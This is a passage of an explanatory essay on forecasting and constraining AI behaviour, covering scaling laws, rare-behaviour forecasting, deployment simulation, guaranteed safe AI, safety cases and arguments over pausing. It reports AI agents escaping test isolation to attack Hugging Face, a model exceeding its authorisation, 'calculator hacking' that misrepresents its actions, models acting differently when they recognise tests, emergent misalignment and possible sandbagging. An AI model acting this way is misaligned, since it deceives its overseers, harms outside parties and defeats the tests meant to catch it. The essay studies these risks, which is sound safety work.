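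Here too, two different systems can produce the same record. One system reports what it believes, while another gives the answer it predicts its human graders would judge to be true. If the graders make no mistakes during training, the two systems give the same answers and get the same reward. Their answers differ only when the graders would be wrong, for example because a sensor has failed and the AI can tell but the graders can't.

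The theorem rules out only a guarantee of honesty. Training might still produce an honest system most of the time, and the theorem doesn't cover methods that examine a system's internals as well as its behaviour.

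## How well trends and tests have predicted AI behaviour

A theoretical bound on behaviour under distribution shift has to allow for every world model that fits past observations, even far-fetched ones. Developers deciding whether to train or release a system usually rely on measurements instead. They extrapolate from smaller or earlier models and test the new one.

A forecast about an AI model may predict its training loss, its capabilities or its dispositions. Training loss measures how badly the model predicts its data. A capability is something the model can do, such as fixing a bug in a program. A disposition is something it tends to do, such as admitting that it couldn't fix the bug. A model may be able to deceive its users but almost never do it, so forecasting its capabilities isn't enough to forecast its conduct. So far, loss has been the easiest of the three to predict.

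### Extrapolating the loss

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to its size, data or computing power. A common form is

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

Here C is the computing power used in training, and E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computing power. A and α determine how large the avoidable part of the loss is and how quickly it shrinks as C grows. Developers train several small models, fit E, A and α to the results, and use them to calculate the loss of a much larger model before training it.

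In this invented example, the first three rows are finished training runs and the last two are forecasts.

| Computing power | Loss | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.70 | |
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 2.34 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 2.21 (forecast) | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 2.11 (forecast) | 0.10 |

Each tenfold increase in computing power reduces the loss by 80% as much as the previous one did. If that pattern continued forever, the loss would approach E, which is 1.70.

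Errors grow with the length of the extrapolation. If the third run had reached 2.35 instead of 2.34, the forecast for 1,000 units would rise by less than 0.03 and the forecast for 10,000 by about 0.04, but E would rise from 1.70 to 1.90.

Genewein and colleagues describe scaling laws as highly predictive over a limited range, but note that simple ones sometimes fail. Nguyen says such regularities apply less widely than the laws of physics. The same law of gravity applies to objects on the ground and to the Moon's orbit, whereas regularities in deep learning typically hold only in settings close to the one where researchers found them.

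### From loss to tasks

Few people care about a model's loss for its own sake. To forecast a score on some task, researchers need a second formula, such as

score = a × exp(c × x) + b

where x measures how badly the model predicts a chosen body of text. Suppose that a is 3, c is −1 and b is 0.25, the score from guessing on a test with four options. A model with x = 3 then scores 0.40, and one with x = 2 scores 0.66.

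*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly in this way. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too erratically to forecast, or showed no trend.

Loss is probably easier to predict than task scores because it averages over very many small predictions, so sudden changes in a few of them barely affect it. A task score can depend on a few abilities and on strict marking. If a task needs ten correct steps in a row and a model gets each step right half the time, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. At 80% per step it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. Steady improvement on each step can therefore produce a sudden jump in the task score. Researchers can sometimes remove such jumps by scoring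 the steps separately, but Lourie and colleagues note that some remain under other measures.

Lourie and colleagues also found that seemingly minor choices could change the trend. On CoQA, a question-answering task, models trained on the RedPajama dataset seemed to improve sooner than models trained on the C4 dataset when loss was measured on text from C4. When loss was measured on computer code, the order reversed. Scores on another task, CommonsenseQA, rose and fell in one research group's models but followed a clean trend in another's. The study used existing results from two projects, so the 39% may not apply to the largest models or to better-designed forecasts.

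The link between loss and capability seems to be tighter when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models with equal loss have similar capabilities when their pretraining data are fixed, even if they differ in size and architecture. This is encouraging for prediction if the first AGI has a new architecture. But the finding concerns pretraining and may not cover abilities that come from reinforcement learning afterwards.

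### Rating the demands of a task

A user also can't tell from an average score whether the model will succeed at a particular task. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) proposes rating each task by how much it demands on 18 scales, using written rules that people can apply to any question. The model's results on rated tasks determine its ability level on each scale. A separate program, called an assessor, then uses the ratings of a new task to predict whether the model will succeed.

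For example, suppose a model usually succeeds on tasks up to level 4 for specialist knowledge but only up to level 2 for multi-step reasoning. An assessor could predict that it will answer a level 4 factual question correctly but fail a puzzle that needs little knowledge and level 3 reasoning, even if both came from the same benchmark. The method also rates how hard it is to guess the answer, since a lucky guess is poor evidence of ability.

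The method can predict whether a model will succeed at an untested task, provided the task's demands resemble those of tested tasks. It would presumably do worse on a task that needed an ability not covered by the 18 scales. It also does not predict which approach a model will take when several would succeed.

### Behaviours too rare to appear in a test

A developer might test a model on 1,000 prompts and then release it to users who send billions. If the model does something dangerous once in a million prompts, the test will almost certainly miss it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast such behaviours from small samples that contained none of them.

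The researchers measured each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it would produce the behaviour on any one attempt, rather than recording only whether it did. For a particular harmful answer, they could calculate this by multiplying together the probabilities that the model gave to the answer's tokens. They didn't have to wait for the answer to appear, so the method works even for an answer with a probability of one in a billion.

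The most dangerous prompts account for much of the risk, and a larger sample will usually contain worse ones. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the highest flood in a century, suggests how fast the maximum should grow. If p is the highest elicitation probability that one would expect among n prompts, then approximately

−log p = k × n^(−β)

so −log p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 10^−8 and the worst of 1,000 has 10^−6. The exponent has gone from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. The forecast for 10,000 prompts is therefore 10^−4.5, and for 100,000 it is about 10^−3.4, or roughly 1 in 2,400. Jones and colleagues fitted their curve to the ten highest probabilities in each test set.

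The main experiment used requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts of the worst result among 90,000 prompts, based on only 900 prompts, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over a wider range of settings, including test sets of only 100 prompts, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of concentrating on the highest, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

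They also forecast a model's dispositions. They gave the model different standing instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions with a power-seeking or self-preserving option. From a small sample of instructions, they forecast the highest probability that any instruction in a larger set would give of the model choosing that option. The forecasts were wrong by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no instruction in the sample had made the model favour the bad option. A model may also answer such questions differently from how it would act during real work.

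Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search for rare behaviour in stages, which breaks one tiny probability into several larger ones. If 10% of prompts produce moderately bad behaviour, 10% of those produce worse behaviour, and 10% of those produce severe behaviour, the overall probability is 0.1%. A tester who concentrates on the worst prompts at each stage needs far fewer attempts than one who samples at random. Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate the probability that models would consume computing resources to a severe degree. Their probabilities apply to prompts generated by another language model, so a developer would still have to check how closely those prompts resemble what users send.

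Jones and colleagues similarly assume that the prompts after release are of the same kind as those in the test. They didn't study what happens when attackers adapt or users find new applications. Their largest forecast was for a sample 1,000 times the size of the test set, but a popular model receives many times more prompts than that.

### Replaying real conversations

Most safety tests cover only situations that somebody anticipated, so they can miss kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought of. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method used at OpenAI that avoids part of this problem. The researchers take real conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. The share of bad replies is their forecast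 of how often the new model will misbehave after release.

Researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results, although they had updated their prediction method after the model's release. Across three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, which reuses prompts that made earlier models misbehave, was correct 54% of the time.

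However, a correlation across many behaviours can be high because some are always much more common than others. Overall, the simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour about as well as the assumption that they would match its predecessor's. But the simulation was more accurate than that assumption for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed substantially.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments, and calculate that with a perfect copy, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

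Replaying conversations is harder for agents, which change files and send messages as they work. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the tools' responses. To check the results, they showed a third model a real record and a simulated one and asked it which was real. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the imitation was basic. When the imitating model had the original record, a copy of the code and other information, the error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

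Past conversations also can't include requests that people will make only once a more capable model exists. Simulations can miss rare disasters too. If a model would do something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of showing it.

### When a model recognises a test

Williams and colleagues also measured how easily GPT-5.2 could tell tests from ordinary use. They showed a separate copy of the model the complete record of a test or a real conversation and asked which it was. The copy classified 98.9–100% of records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It seemed to rely largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

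A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about whether it is being tested while it works. In alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was in such a test in 1.2–26.8% of cases, depending on the test. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations. Monitors also judged this reasoning to have influenced the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated conversations.

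A model that can recognise tests could break rules far more often in real use than in testing. Suppose a model breaks a rule 1% of the time when it thinks a situation is real and never when it thinks it is in a test. If it recognises 99% of tests, it will break the rule in only 0.01% of them. If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, it will break the rule in 0.95% of real conversations, which is 95 times the rate in tests. Running more tests of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the test rate, but wouldn't show how often the model breaks the rule in real conversations.

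Simulated conversations came much closer to ordinary use. All three of the researchers' measures of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in ordinary use. This similarity might not last, because a more capable model could notice smaller differences. Two of the measures also depend on the model's written reasoning, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that future models' reasoning may be harder to read, or that the models may learn to hide their intentions.

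### What experts failed to foresee

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported an accidental finding. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user. The model's answers to unrelated questions then sometimes included statements about wanting to harm people or take over the world, although the training data contained nothing of the kind. They called this emergent misalignment.

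*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict that fine-tuning a model on a narrow harmful task could make it harmful in general, even though fine-tuning was a routine method. The paper's explanation is that models can learn to do only the narrow task, but that being harmful everywhere is a more stable and more efficient solution.

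Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. One of their tests asked a model to complete the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the same model trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the open models did so in both of their training runs, and three others did so in only one.

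Both of the consistently affected open models had more than 200 billion weights, so a developer who first trained smaller models on the insecure code could have found no consistent effect and gone on to train a large one. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the misalignment appeared late in training, after the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average, so stopping early often prevented it.

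The effect can also depend on details that seem irrelevant. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples appeared to realign a misaligned model almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. Someone forecasting from a description of the training data would probably have overlooked the difference in length.

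### Forecasting from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that emergent misalignment can be predicted before training. They recorded a model's internal activity on the planned training data and on 822 test prompts, then calculated how far the activity for each prompt was from the training data's average. After training, the model tended to give more evil answers to prompts that had been closer to that average. The correlation with distance averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset.

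This is good evidence that the misalignment is not spread randomly across prompts. The figure is somewhat inflated, though, because Li and colleagues averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer of each network that gave the best result. They also developed the measure after other researchers had discovered the effect, so a forecaster in 2024 could have calculated the same distances without knowing that they were related to evil answers.

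Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Alignment Forecasting*. They wrote more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would noticeably increase a particular fault, such as flattery or deception. They held back the five most capable models and some of the datasets, so that forecasters had to predict how a stronger model would respond to unfamiliar data.

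Leading AI systems did badly when Chen and colleagues simply asked them for a probability. On a set of questions with equal numbers of yes and no answers, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Anthropic's Fable 5 51.0%. Models that forecast how training would affect them did worse than chance.

A more structured method worked better. An AI system read the dataset and rated how strongly it encouraged the particular fault and how broadly it encouraged bad behaviour. A simple statistical formula combined these ratings with how often the fault had appeared in earlier training runs and how often the model already showed it. The method was right 69.7% of the time on the balanced set. Given one case where the fault appeared and one where it didn't, it gave the first a higher probability 80% of the time.

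On the full set of questions, the fault appeared in about 22% of cases. A forecaster who answered 22% every time would have an average squared error of about 0.172. The structured method reduced this to 0.134, so most of the error remained. The questions measured faults by multiple-choice answers. When Chen and colleagues used their ratings to remove suspicious examples from a real dataset, the resulting models usually gave better multiple-choice answers, but the benefit in open-ended conversation was unclear.

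### An attack during a test, and a release that OpenAI shelved

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its agents' hacking skills, meaning to keep the agents isolated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the testing organisation METR, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

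According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack on 16 July. If earlier tests contained any hints, they did not lead OpenAI to stop the agents in time.

Someone who knew that the agents were pursuing a high score could have predicted that they would look for information about the scoring. But that person could have predicted that the agents would look inside another company's systems only by doubting that the isolation worked. A forecast that covers only the actions available inside a test will miss what the agents do if they can leave it.

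Two months later, a test did influence a decision. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October after the model did not reliably stay within the scope of its authorisation in internal tests. Repeated failures in a test are evidence of a disposition, so OpenAI did not need to forecast accurately how often the model would fail in public use. A clean result would have been harder to interpret, since the model might have behaved well only because it recognised the test.

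## Constraining a system whose actions cannot be predicted

Tests are informative about the situations that developers think to set up. To rule out harm in other situations, developers would have to constrain an AGI before it acts, and a short argument concludes that this is impossible:

1. To constrain a system in advance, people must predict its actions.
2. Nobody can predict an AGI's actions.
3. So nobody can constrain an AGI in advance.

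Yampolskiy's case against completely safe AI is similar. The premise about prediction is roughly true, at least for most of the steps in a month's work, but the premise about constraint is false, as a chess program shows.

### A proof about moves that nobody has seen

Consider again a chess program in which a move generator lists the legal moves and another part picks one. Suppose the part that picks is a large neural network that nobody understands. The list has 20 entries at the start of a game, because each of the eight pawns can advance one or two squares and each of the two knights can jump to two squares. The players can make their first two moves each in 197,281 ways, and the number of possible games soon becomes far too large for anyone to check them all.

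Engineers can prove, without checking any games, that all the program's moves will be legal. They prove that the move generator lists only legal moves in any position, that the program can play only moves from the list, and that it updates its record of the board correctly after every move. The first move is then legal and leads to a position that the program records correctly, so its next move is legal too, and so on until the game ends. The proof still holds if someone replaces the network with a much stronger one.

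People can constrain a system in advance if they can predict a property of its behaviour, even when they can't predict its specific actions. But chess makes this unusually easy, because whether a move is legal depends only on the position and a few facts about the game so far, such as whether the king has moved.

A filter that stopped the program from losing would be much harder to build, because whether a move loses depends on everything that could happen afterwards. Computers have calculated the result of perfect play when seven or fewer pieces are left, so a filter could exclude every move that gives up a win or a draw in those positions. Nobody has done this for the start of the game, or proved that any of the 20 opening moves avoids losing to a perfect opponent.

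### Why "harmless" is harder to specify than "legal"

Avoiding harm is more like avoiding a loss in a game than like following the game's rules, because it depends on later events. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the person and the world, so checking the rule would require a very detailed model of both. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to find out what it believes.

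People who agree about the facts can also disagree about whether someone was harmed. If a doctor gives a patient an accurate but frightening diagnosis that he didn't want to hear, some people will say she harmed him and others will say she didn't. A formal specification has to settle such cases.

Developers might replace harm with something they can measure, but a system may then satisfy the measure without avoiding the harm. For example, a hospital AI that has to keep deaths in the hospital below 2% could do so by sending dying patients home. This illustrates Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be very accurate if the system is good at planning.

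The proof about chess also assumes that the program can act only by choosing a listed move, but a physical system may be able to act in ways nobody listed. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an experiment in which a computer searched for a circuit that produced an oscillating signal. It found one that used tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A proof based on the circuit diagram would have missed this, because the diagram treated the tracks only as wires.

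Some useful safety properties are nearly as easy to define as legality. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and computers that provably reject anyone without the right credentials. Such a synthesiser would constrain an AGI that tried to use it, even if the synthesiser's makers knew nothing about the AGI. It wouldn't stop the AGI from ordering a pathogen the makers hadn't excluded, or from using an older machine. Because the synthesiser can refuse some harmless orders, it doesn't need to separate every harmful case from every harmless one, which no general test can do for programs.

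### Approving a successor

An AGI may also help to design successors more capable than itself, and somebody must then decide whether to run them. A less intelligent agent usually can't predict a smarter one's exact moves, so Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* concludes that whoever approves a successor must do so without knowing exactly what it will observe, think or do.

The approval has to be a general statement, such as "in every situation, whatever the successor does will satisfy this condition", rather than a list of what it will do in each situation. The proof about legal moves is a general statement of this kind. Soares and Fallenstein think existing methods could verify that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but they consider verifying an artificial general that has to run a whole war a different kind of problem. The general would have much more freedom to invent strategies,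 and a condition such as "fight the war acceptably" is much harder to write down.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an agent that builds a much more intelligent successor. The agent has all the power in one sense, because it decides which successor to build, but in another sense the successor does, because of its greater intelligence. The decision to build the successor may be the last point at which the original agent can impose a condition.

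Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve successors very similar to themselves, with similar goals. Each successor approves another in turn, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. In the simplest version, an agent takes an action only after proving from a fixed set of axioms that the action is good by the agent's own standards. Such an agent turns out to have trouble trusting a successor that uses the same axioms:

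1. The parent will build the successor only if it can prove that everything the successor does will be good.
2. It can't list the successor's actions, but it knows that the successor will do only what it has proved to be good.
3. So the parent needs to prove that whatever the successor proves to be good really is good.
4. The successor uses the parent's own axioms, so the parent would have to prove that its own proofs are reliable.
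5. A theorem of logic rules out a general proof of this kind.
6. So the parent can't approve the successor in this way.

The theorem, due to the logician Martin Löb, concerns statements of the form "if these axioms prove a claim, then the claim is true". A system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove such a statement only for claims it can already prove. An agent that could prove it for every claim could therefore prove every claim, including false ones.

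Suppose the successor might one day rewrite its own memory system. The parent can prove "if the successor proves the rewrite good, then it is good" only if the parent can already prove that the rewrite is good. It would also have to prove this for every other action the successor might take, which requires the list of actions that Vinge's principle rules out. An agent that accepts only proofs can't use the natural argument that "it reasons as I do, and my reasoning is sound, so its reasoning is sound".

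The parent can avoid this problem by giving its successor weaker axioms that it can prove reliable. But the successor must then give its own successor even weaker axioms. If there are ten extra axioms and each generation drops one, the eleventh generation has none left to drop.

It is uncertain how much this matters for agents that don't insist on proof. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that many of the same obstacles carried over to early systems of logic that used probabilities. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically, although he didn't prove that such agents would tile. They sketch some basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had already conceded in *New report* (2015) that real agents were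 unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs.

Today's models certainly don't, so the theorem is no reason to expect them to refuse to build successors. A trained model might approve a successor on weak evidence, which would be more dangerous than refusing. Developers who use one model to check the next also face an informal version of the problem. If both models have the same blind spot, the older one may approve behaviour it should have caught.

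### Checking outputs against a model of the world

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a family of methods, called guaranteed safe AI, that do not require knowledge of the learned algorithm. A world model, built separately from the AI, describes how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier uses the world model to check whether the outputs satisfy the specification.

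Suppose an AI proposes settings for a power station. The world model gives the range of temperatures that could result, and the verifier tries to prove that the chance of exceeding a safe limit is below, say, one in a million. If the proof succeeds, the station uses the settings; otherwise it keeps running on a simpler controller. The proof is about the settings and their effects, so developers need to know a great deal about power stations, but the AI could be a neural network that nobody understands.

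The world model doesn't have to be exact. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply from one of the proposal's co-authors, gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which can be true without being precise. A world model can also allow for several things a person might do without predicting which one. But the more possibilities it allows, the fewer plans will pass verification. A self-driving car that had to allow for any pedestrian stepping into the road at any moment would hardly be able to move.

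Dalrymple and colleagues also show how errors in the world model weaken a guarantee. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, then a plan that is safe according to the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

over n steps. With ε = 0.001, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. They therefore suggest that people might approve a system for a limited time and switch it off, or move it to a safe mode, unless it passes again.

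Critics doubt that anyone can build good enough world models. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof can only be about a simplified description of the world. One of his examples is the Perseverance spacecraft, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers had a guarantee that the software would run as designed, but not that the landing would succeed or that no transistor would fail. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the approach only moves the problem, because developers have to convince people that the world model matches the world. He would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

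The co-author replies that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are at least written down, so other people can check them. Engineers can also monitor the system and switch to a backup controller if events don't match the model. In one arrangement, the verifier has to prove only that the backup could still return the system to safety after the next couple of steps. This suits a power station, where a temperature rises gradually and can come down again, but not an AI that writes to people or publishes code, because a backup controller can't undo the effects of a message someone has already read.

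Dalrymple and colleagues add that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then it must be possible to model the world accurately enough to check them. This doesn't quite follow, because a harmful plan needs an accurate model of only one route to its goal, while a guarantee has to cover every route. The accurate model might also exist only inside the AI, in a form that nobody can read.

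The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency, has funded research on this approach since 2024. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised statement from May 2026, Ammann reports that the programme moved £18 million from training AI models to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. ARIA (2025) explained in an interview that many of the abilities it had meant to fund now seemed likely to be developed anyway. Ammann also writes that timely international agreement to put powerful AI behind such checks has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, for example with software that is provably free of certain security flaws. Such proofs would protect possible targets of an AGI but would not confine the AGI itself.

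### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI proposal, has put forward a related design called Scientist AI. It would explain the world and answer questions about it without having goals or acting to achieve them. People could use it for research or to screen the actions of a separate AI agent. It would estimate the chance that each proposed action would cause harm and block the action if the chance was too high.

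The estimate would take in several theories instead of only the most likely one. Suppose the system gives theory A a probability of 90% and theory B a probability of 10%. According to A, an action has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, and according to B, a 20% chance. The overall chance is

0.90 × 0.001 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.0209

or about 2%. If the limit were 1%, the guard would block the action, even though the more likely theory says that it is almost certainly safe. Dalrymple and colleagues describe ways to train a neural network to estimate the probabilities of theories, with estimates that should improve as it gets more computing power.

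The developers wouldn't need to know the agent's algorithm, but they would need to know a good deal about the guard's. A guard that had picked up goals in training could give false estimates, and Friedl and colleagues proved that feedback on behaviour alone can't guarantee that a system reports its beliefs honestly. Bengio hopes to avoid this by training the guard only to explain and predict, never to bring about results. That may make goals less likely, but developers would still have to check whether the finished model had any.

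A company could also end up running an agent even if the predictor it used had no goals. Someone could ask the predictor which action would be most likely to make the company rich, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again.

### Arguing that a system is safe enough

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Unlike guaranteed safe AI, it doesn't have to include a mathematical proof. It can combine tests, theory and physical barriers, and the knowledge it requires depends on which of these it uses. Dalrymple and colleagues use bridges to illustrate the value of theory. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. A better understanding of engineering later brought the rate below 0.4% a decade.

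A case based on tests can treat the algorithm as a black box, but it needs a lot of testing. Dalrymple and colleagues say that if a self-driving car covers a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But if the true rate were exactly one in a million, the car would still have about a 37% chance of completing the distance without a failure. Testers would need about three million miles without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, and the result would hold only if other drivers kept behaving as they did during the test.

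A safety case based on barriers can also be made without knowing the AGI's algorithm, provided the barriers fail independently. If each of two barriers fails once in 1,000 attempts, both will fail together about once in a million. But if whatever defeats one barrier also defeats the other half the time, both will fail once in 2,000. Independence is a reasonable assumption for two sensors from different makers, but much less reasonable when a single AGI is trying to get past both barriers, since it might use what it learned from one to defeat the other.

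In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for training runs. These are harder to write than safety cases for finished models because the learned algorithm doesn't exist when the run begins. Developers can't cite tests of it, so they would have to rely on evidence from smaller models, the isolation of the computers, and rules for stopping the run if something goes wrong. Waiting for the finished model would leave the training period uncovered, and AI systems can cause harm before release, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

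### Should safety work wait for a system to test?

Byrnes thinks people should work on AGI safety long before they know the algorithm. He points out that the physicist Enrico Fermi had worked out how to control a nuclear chain reaction with control rods before he started the first one. Byrnes would like at least a rough solution for AGI ten years in advance, and preferably twenty.

One reason he gives is that researchers are already choosing which designs to pursue, and could favour safer ones if they knew which those were. Another is that nobody knows how long a solution will take, or whether there is one. Finally, even a correct argument that a design is dangerous might take decades to convince the people who have built careers on it. He accepts that much further work will be possible only when the design is known.

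One argument for waiting is that research on an imaginary system may solve the wrong problem. The work on tiling began with agents that act on formal proofs, but the most capable systems turned out to be trained networks. Researchers discovered emergent misalignment, which experts had failed to predict, by fine-tuning a real model. In its 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic argued that some of the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, and would be very hard to study without them. This argument supports Anthropic's own work building such systems, but it could still be correct.

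Soares and Fallenstein think researchers can study now exactly what problem a safe system has to solve, but that explaining why a particular system solves it must wait until that system exists. Their model is Claude Shannon's 1950 account of computer chess, which described perfect play as a search through a tree of all possible moves and replies. The tree is far too large to build, but the idea explained what practical programs were approximating. Edgar Allan Poe, writing in 1836 without this idea, had argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position.

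The example supports early theory only if AGI is like chess in this respect. Soares and Fallenstein admit that practice has often come before theory in other fields, but they argue that this order is unacceptable when mistakes could cost lives.

### One attempt or many

Yudkowsky has a different objection to waiting, which is that people may be unable to survive the test they are waiting for. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism that he published in 2022, he argues that alignment has to work on the "first critical try". In outline:

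1. At some point, developers will run a system that could kill everyone if it had the wrong goals.
2. Weaker systems can't do this, so their good behaviour is poor evidence of how a system will behave once it can.
3. If the safety method fails on the first system that can, nobody will be left to correct it.
4. So the method has to work the first time, without a test under the conditions that matter.

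In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on the ground for years, but they can't go and repair it after launch.

Christiano replied to Yudkowsky's list the same year. He accepted that people can't recover from every failure, but argued that they can still learn from earlier failures they survive. If developers release slightly more capable systems one after another, each can reveal problems while the problems are still small enough to fix.

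Some invented numbers make the disagreement clearer. Suppose there are ten stages between today's systems and one that could kill everyone, with a 5% chance of serious failure at each. If any failure were fatal, the chance of surviving all ten would be about 60% (0.95^10). If people could recover from failures at the first nine, it would be 95%. Yudkowsky argues that the last stage differs in kind from the others, so success at the first nine is weak evidence about it. If the chance of failure at the last stage is 90%, the chance of survival is only 10%, even if people can recover from every earlier failure.

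Much therefore depends on whether the last failure would resemble the earlier ones. If systems that will later seize power first make clumsy attempts to do so, developers will have something to study. Byrnes worries that they might draw the wrong lesson. If supervisors catch a system trying to deceive them and penalise the behaviour, the system may learn to avoid getting caught instead of learning to be honest. Several months without an incident would not show which it had learned.

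The attack on Hugging Face can support either side. People survived it, investigated it and could change their methods afterwards, as one would expect from Christiano's argument. But OpenAI took about a week after the attack ended to conclude that its own agents were probably responsible, and a more capable system might do something irreversible in less time.

### What this implies for a pause

If Yudkowsky is right, developers should stop before they build a system that could kill everyone, and approaching that point in smaller steps doesn't help much. He and Soares call for an international halt to give people time to find a method they have good reason to trust on the first attempt, so they don't think the halt should end on a fixed date.

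By Byrnes's argument, extra time is valuable only if people use it for safety research. He also doubts that "we" can simply stop, because AI researchers work all over the world and disagree about practically everything, and some work in secret. His argument favours influencing which designs they pursue now, whether or not a pause happens.

People who think useful safety work needs a real system would consider an early pause a waste of time. On this view, the best time to pause would be when developers have a model capable enough to show the problems but not to cause a catastrophe. They could then spend months studying it before training the next one.

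Gradual deployment requires many smaller pauses of this kind. Before each increase in capability, the developer would have to show that the last system behaved acceptably and that the next is similar enough for this to be good evidence of how it will behave. A safety case could set out the argument, and checks like those in guaranteed safe AI could limit what the system does meanwhile. This works only if the developer is willing to stop when the argument fails, even if a competitor carries on.

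It also requires knowing roughly how close a model is to being able to cause a catastrophe. Developers would have to judge this from capability tests and by extrapolating from earlier models. If a system recognised the tests and had a reason to underperform on them, it could pass the capability level at which developers had meant to stop.
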